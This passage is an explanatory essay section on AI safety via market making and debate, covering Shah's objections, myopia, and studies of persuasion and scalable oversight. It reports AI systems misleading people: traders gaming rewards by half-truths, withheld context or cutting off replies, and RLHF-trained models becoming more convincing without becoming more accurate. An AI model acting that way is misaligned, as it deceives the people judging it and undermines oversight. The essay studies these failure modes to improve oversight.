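3. The market maker reads the argument and states a new probability, p₁. They repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing.
4. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, p*.

The market maker's reward for each prediction is its expected log score,

p* log pₜ + (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ),

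so it does best by predicting p* exactly. The trader's reward for each argument is |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|, the size of the change. After training, people use the market maker to answer questions and discard the trader.

Suppose the question is whether a used car will break down. The market maker starts with a prediction of 0.5. The trader mentions that the timing belt is original, and the prediction rises to 0.9. The trader then adds that the belt shows little wear, and the prediction falls to 0.7, which is also the person's final estimate. The trader's reward is 0.4 for the first remark and 0.2 for the second. Over many such cases, the market maker learns to start at 0.7. It also learns not to move to 0.9 after the first remark, because the second usually follows. The trader then gets no reward for a half-truth if it would be rewarded for completing it.

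Hubinger claims that no further argument could change a stable prediction. The market maker's prediction would then be what the person would think after hearing everything relevant. For questions with many possible answers, the trader's reward is KL(pₜ₊₁‖pₜ), the expected predictive gain from the market maker's change of forecast, assuming the new forecast is right.

None of these formulas depends on whether the car breaks down. If people keep believing an invented story about the gearbox no matter what else they hear, the market maker gets the full reward for predicting that belief. Hubinger acknowledges that some false arguments may convince people more than any true one, even after they have heard every reply. He hopes to reduce this risk by letting the trader question earlier versions of itself and inspect their internal workings. A trader that exposed its own earlier lie would reverse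 the prediction and earn a large reward.

A trader could also stop the person from hearing the replies. One commenter imagined a first argument that gives someone an extreme opinion and persuades them to read nothing more. The person's prediction would then be stable, and the trader would have earned as much as it could.

Some questions take too long to settle during training. Another commenter asked what would happen if an educated person in 1690 were asked "Is liberal democracy a good idea?", which people have debated for centuries without settling. If training stops after a fixed number of arguments, the market maker learns to predict whatever the person thinks at that point. If training stops only when opinions settle, nobody knows what the market maker will do with questions that take longer than any it was trained on. Hubinger regards that as an open problem about how neural networks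 generalise.

### Does the market settle on the truth?

The AI researcher Rohin Shah doubted that training would reach the stable point even for honest arguments. He imagined many coin flips that both models can see, while the person can look at only one coin at a time. The person estimates the total number of heads by adding the heads seen so far to half the number of unseen coins.

Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 520 of which show heads, and there is time for ten arguments. If the trader reveals ten coins at random, the person's final estimate will be between 495 and 505. The market maker has the correct answer, 520, but its reward depends on the person's estimate, so it should predict about 500. Each coin moves the estimate by half a head, so the trader can earn a reward every time.

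Shah's point also applies when there is time to reveal every coin. If the trader always revealed them all, the market maker would give the true number from the start and the trader would earn nothing. A trader that sometimes revealed a random coin and sometimes stayed silent would be harder to predict and would earn more, so training could lead away from the outcome in which everyone learns the truth.

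Hubinger replied that such a trader would be considering how its habits affect what the market maker has learned. He wants a myopic trader, which maximises the reward for its current argument and treats the market maker as fixed. He also needs myopia because a trader that planned ahead could increase its total reward by releasing information in small pieces. Revealing 100 fair coins one by one moves the estimated number of heads by a total of 50, while revealing them all at once moves it by only about 4 on average, because heads and tails cancel. Shah asked how to train a trader to be myopic in this sense. Hubinger suggested having another AI system inspect it, but said that whether this would work was "still pretty unknown".

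They also disagreed about how hard a question the method could answer. Suppose a person can check only the sum of two numbers and wants the total of a list of 1,000 numbers. In a debate, each side can state a total for the list and for each half of it. The debaters then continue with whichever half they disagree about, and reach a single number in about ten steps. Shah argued that in market making the person has no reason to trust the trader's totals for the halves, so the trader has to go through nearly the whole list.

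Hubinger answered that the trader could cite the market maker's own predictions for the two halves of the list, and the person would only have to add them. If the market maker is right about short lists, this makes it right about longer ones. Shah objected that outside arithmetic, it may not be clear which of two questions is simpler, and arguments could then be circular. The trader could justify "8 − 5 = 2" by citing a prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify that prediction by citing another that 8 − 5 = 2.

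### Trying it with language models

In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), Cameron Holmes showed that openly available language models could play the roles, but didn't train the models. In *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues ran a larger test, also without training. They prompted two copies of the same model to act as market maker and trader for at most ten rounds, stopping early if the last three predictions were within 0.2 of one another. They then checked whether the market maker's last answer was right more often than its first.

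Across five sets of factual, ethical and common-sense questions, the average change ranged from +6 to +10 percentage points for Qwen3 models, −1 to +3 for GPT models, and −1 to +5 for Llama models. Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model gained 20 points on questions about justice, while the larger of two open GPT models lost 3 points on everyday moral dilemmas.

These changes show how well models revise their answers when another copy challenges them. They don't test Hubinger's incentives, because neither model earned a reward and no person gave a final opinion. Gho and colleagues assumed that both models took part in good faith, although the prompt told the trader to move the prediction as far as it could. Some of the gain may have come simply from giving the market maker more time to think.

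### How easily people are misled

Market making and learning the prior both depend on how people respond to what they read. Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations but only slightly more accurate. Training AI systems on people's judgments can make this problem worse.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether the models' answers were correct. Although nobody had instructed the models to deceive people, the training made them more convincing without making them better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for computer programs.

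In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions made them up to 27% more so. When these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Hubinger's scheme also rewards a trader for being persuasive, so it relies on later arguments to correct the effect of inaccurate ones.

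### What an opponent adds

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a seller benefits from leaving out the context of a claim. A buyer thinks an event has a probability of 0.1. The seller knows a striking fact that would raise this estimate to 0.4, and some context that would bring it back down to 0.2. The table shows the gain in log score that the buyer would expect after reading each message, and the gain that someone who knew both the fact and the context would expect.

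| What the seller reveals | Buyer's forecast | Gain the buyer expects (nats) | Gain expected with both facts (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The striking fact | 0.4 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| The fact and its context | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If the buyer pays according to how valuable the message seems when read, the seller earns about seven times as much by leaving out the context. The seller expects to lose money by leaving it out if the buyer waits for the outcome and pays according to how much the message actually improved the forecast. For the many questions with no outcome to wait for, an opponent can instead be paid for adding the missing context, which improves the forecast by an expected 0.09 nats.

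Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh turn this into a training method that generalises market making. Copies of an AI system take turns adding information until none expects to gain by adding more. The person then uses everything they have read to work out how much each contribution improved their decision, and rewards the copies accordingly. In equilibrium, the first copy sends a message that no later copy can gain by challenging, and the others stay silent. If several messages meet this condition, the first copy sends the one that seems most valuable on its own.

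This doesn't always favour the best answer. Suppose a true claim and a misleading reply to it are both easy to produce, but the evidence that answers the reply costs 100 to produce. If defending the claim is worth less than that, the first copy won't make the claim. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that an equilibrium is never worse than the best answer by more than the cost of defending that answer, but they haven't proved this.

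In a debate, two explainers argue for opposite answers and only the one who convinces the judge wins. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested this with human judges who answered questions about a story they couldn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time when two human experts who had read the story argued for different answers, and 74% of the time when a single expert argued for one answer, which was correct half the time.

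*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found a similar benefit with AI advisers. People judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing from either one AI adviser or two on opposite sides. Debate improved their accuracy by 10% overall over a single adviser. The improvement was about 15% for people who started with mainstream beliefs but only about 5% for sceptics, who were more likely to be wrong.

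An opponent also needs to know something the judge doesn't. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used language models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task in the study. It also clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the results of that comparison were mixed when everyone had the same information.

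Debate is weakest when a false argument is too long or complicated for the honest side to refute. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can present an argument with many plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step. The judge then has no good way to tell who is right, because the honest debater can only deny a detailed argument.
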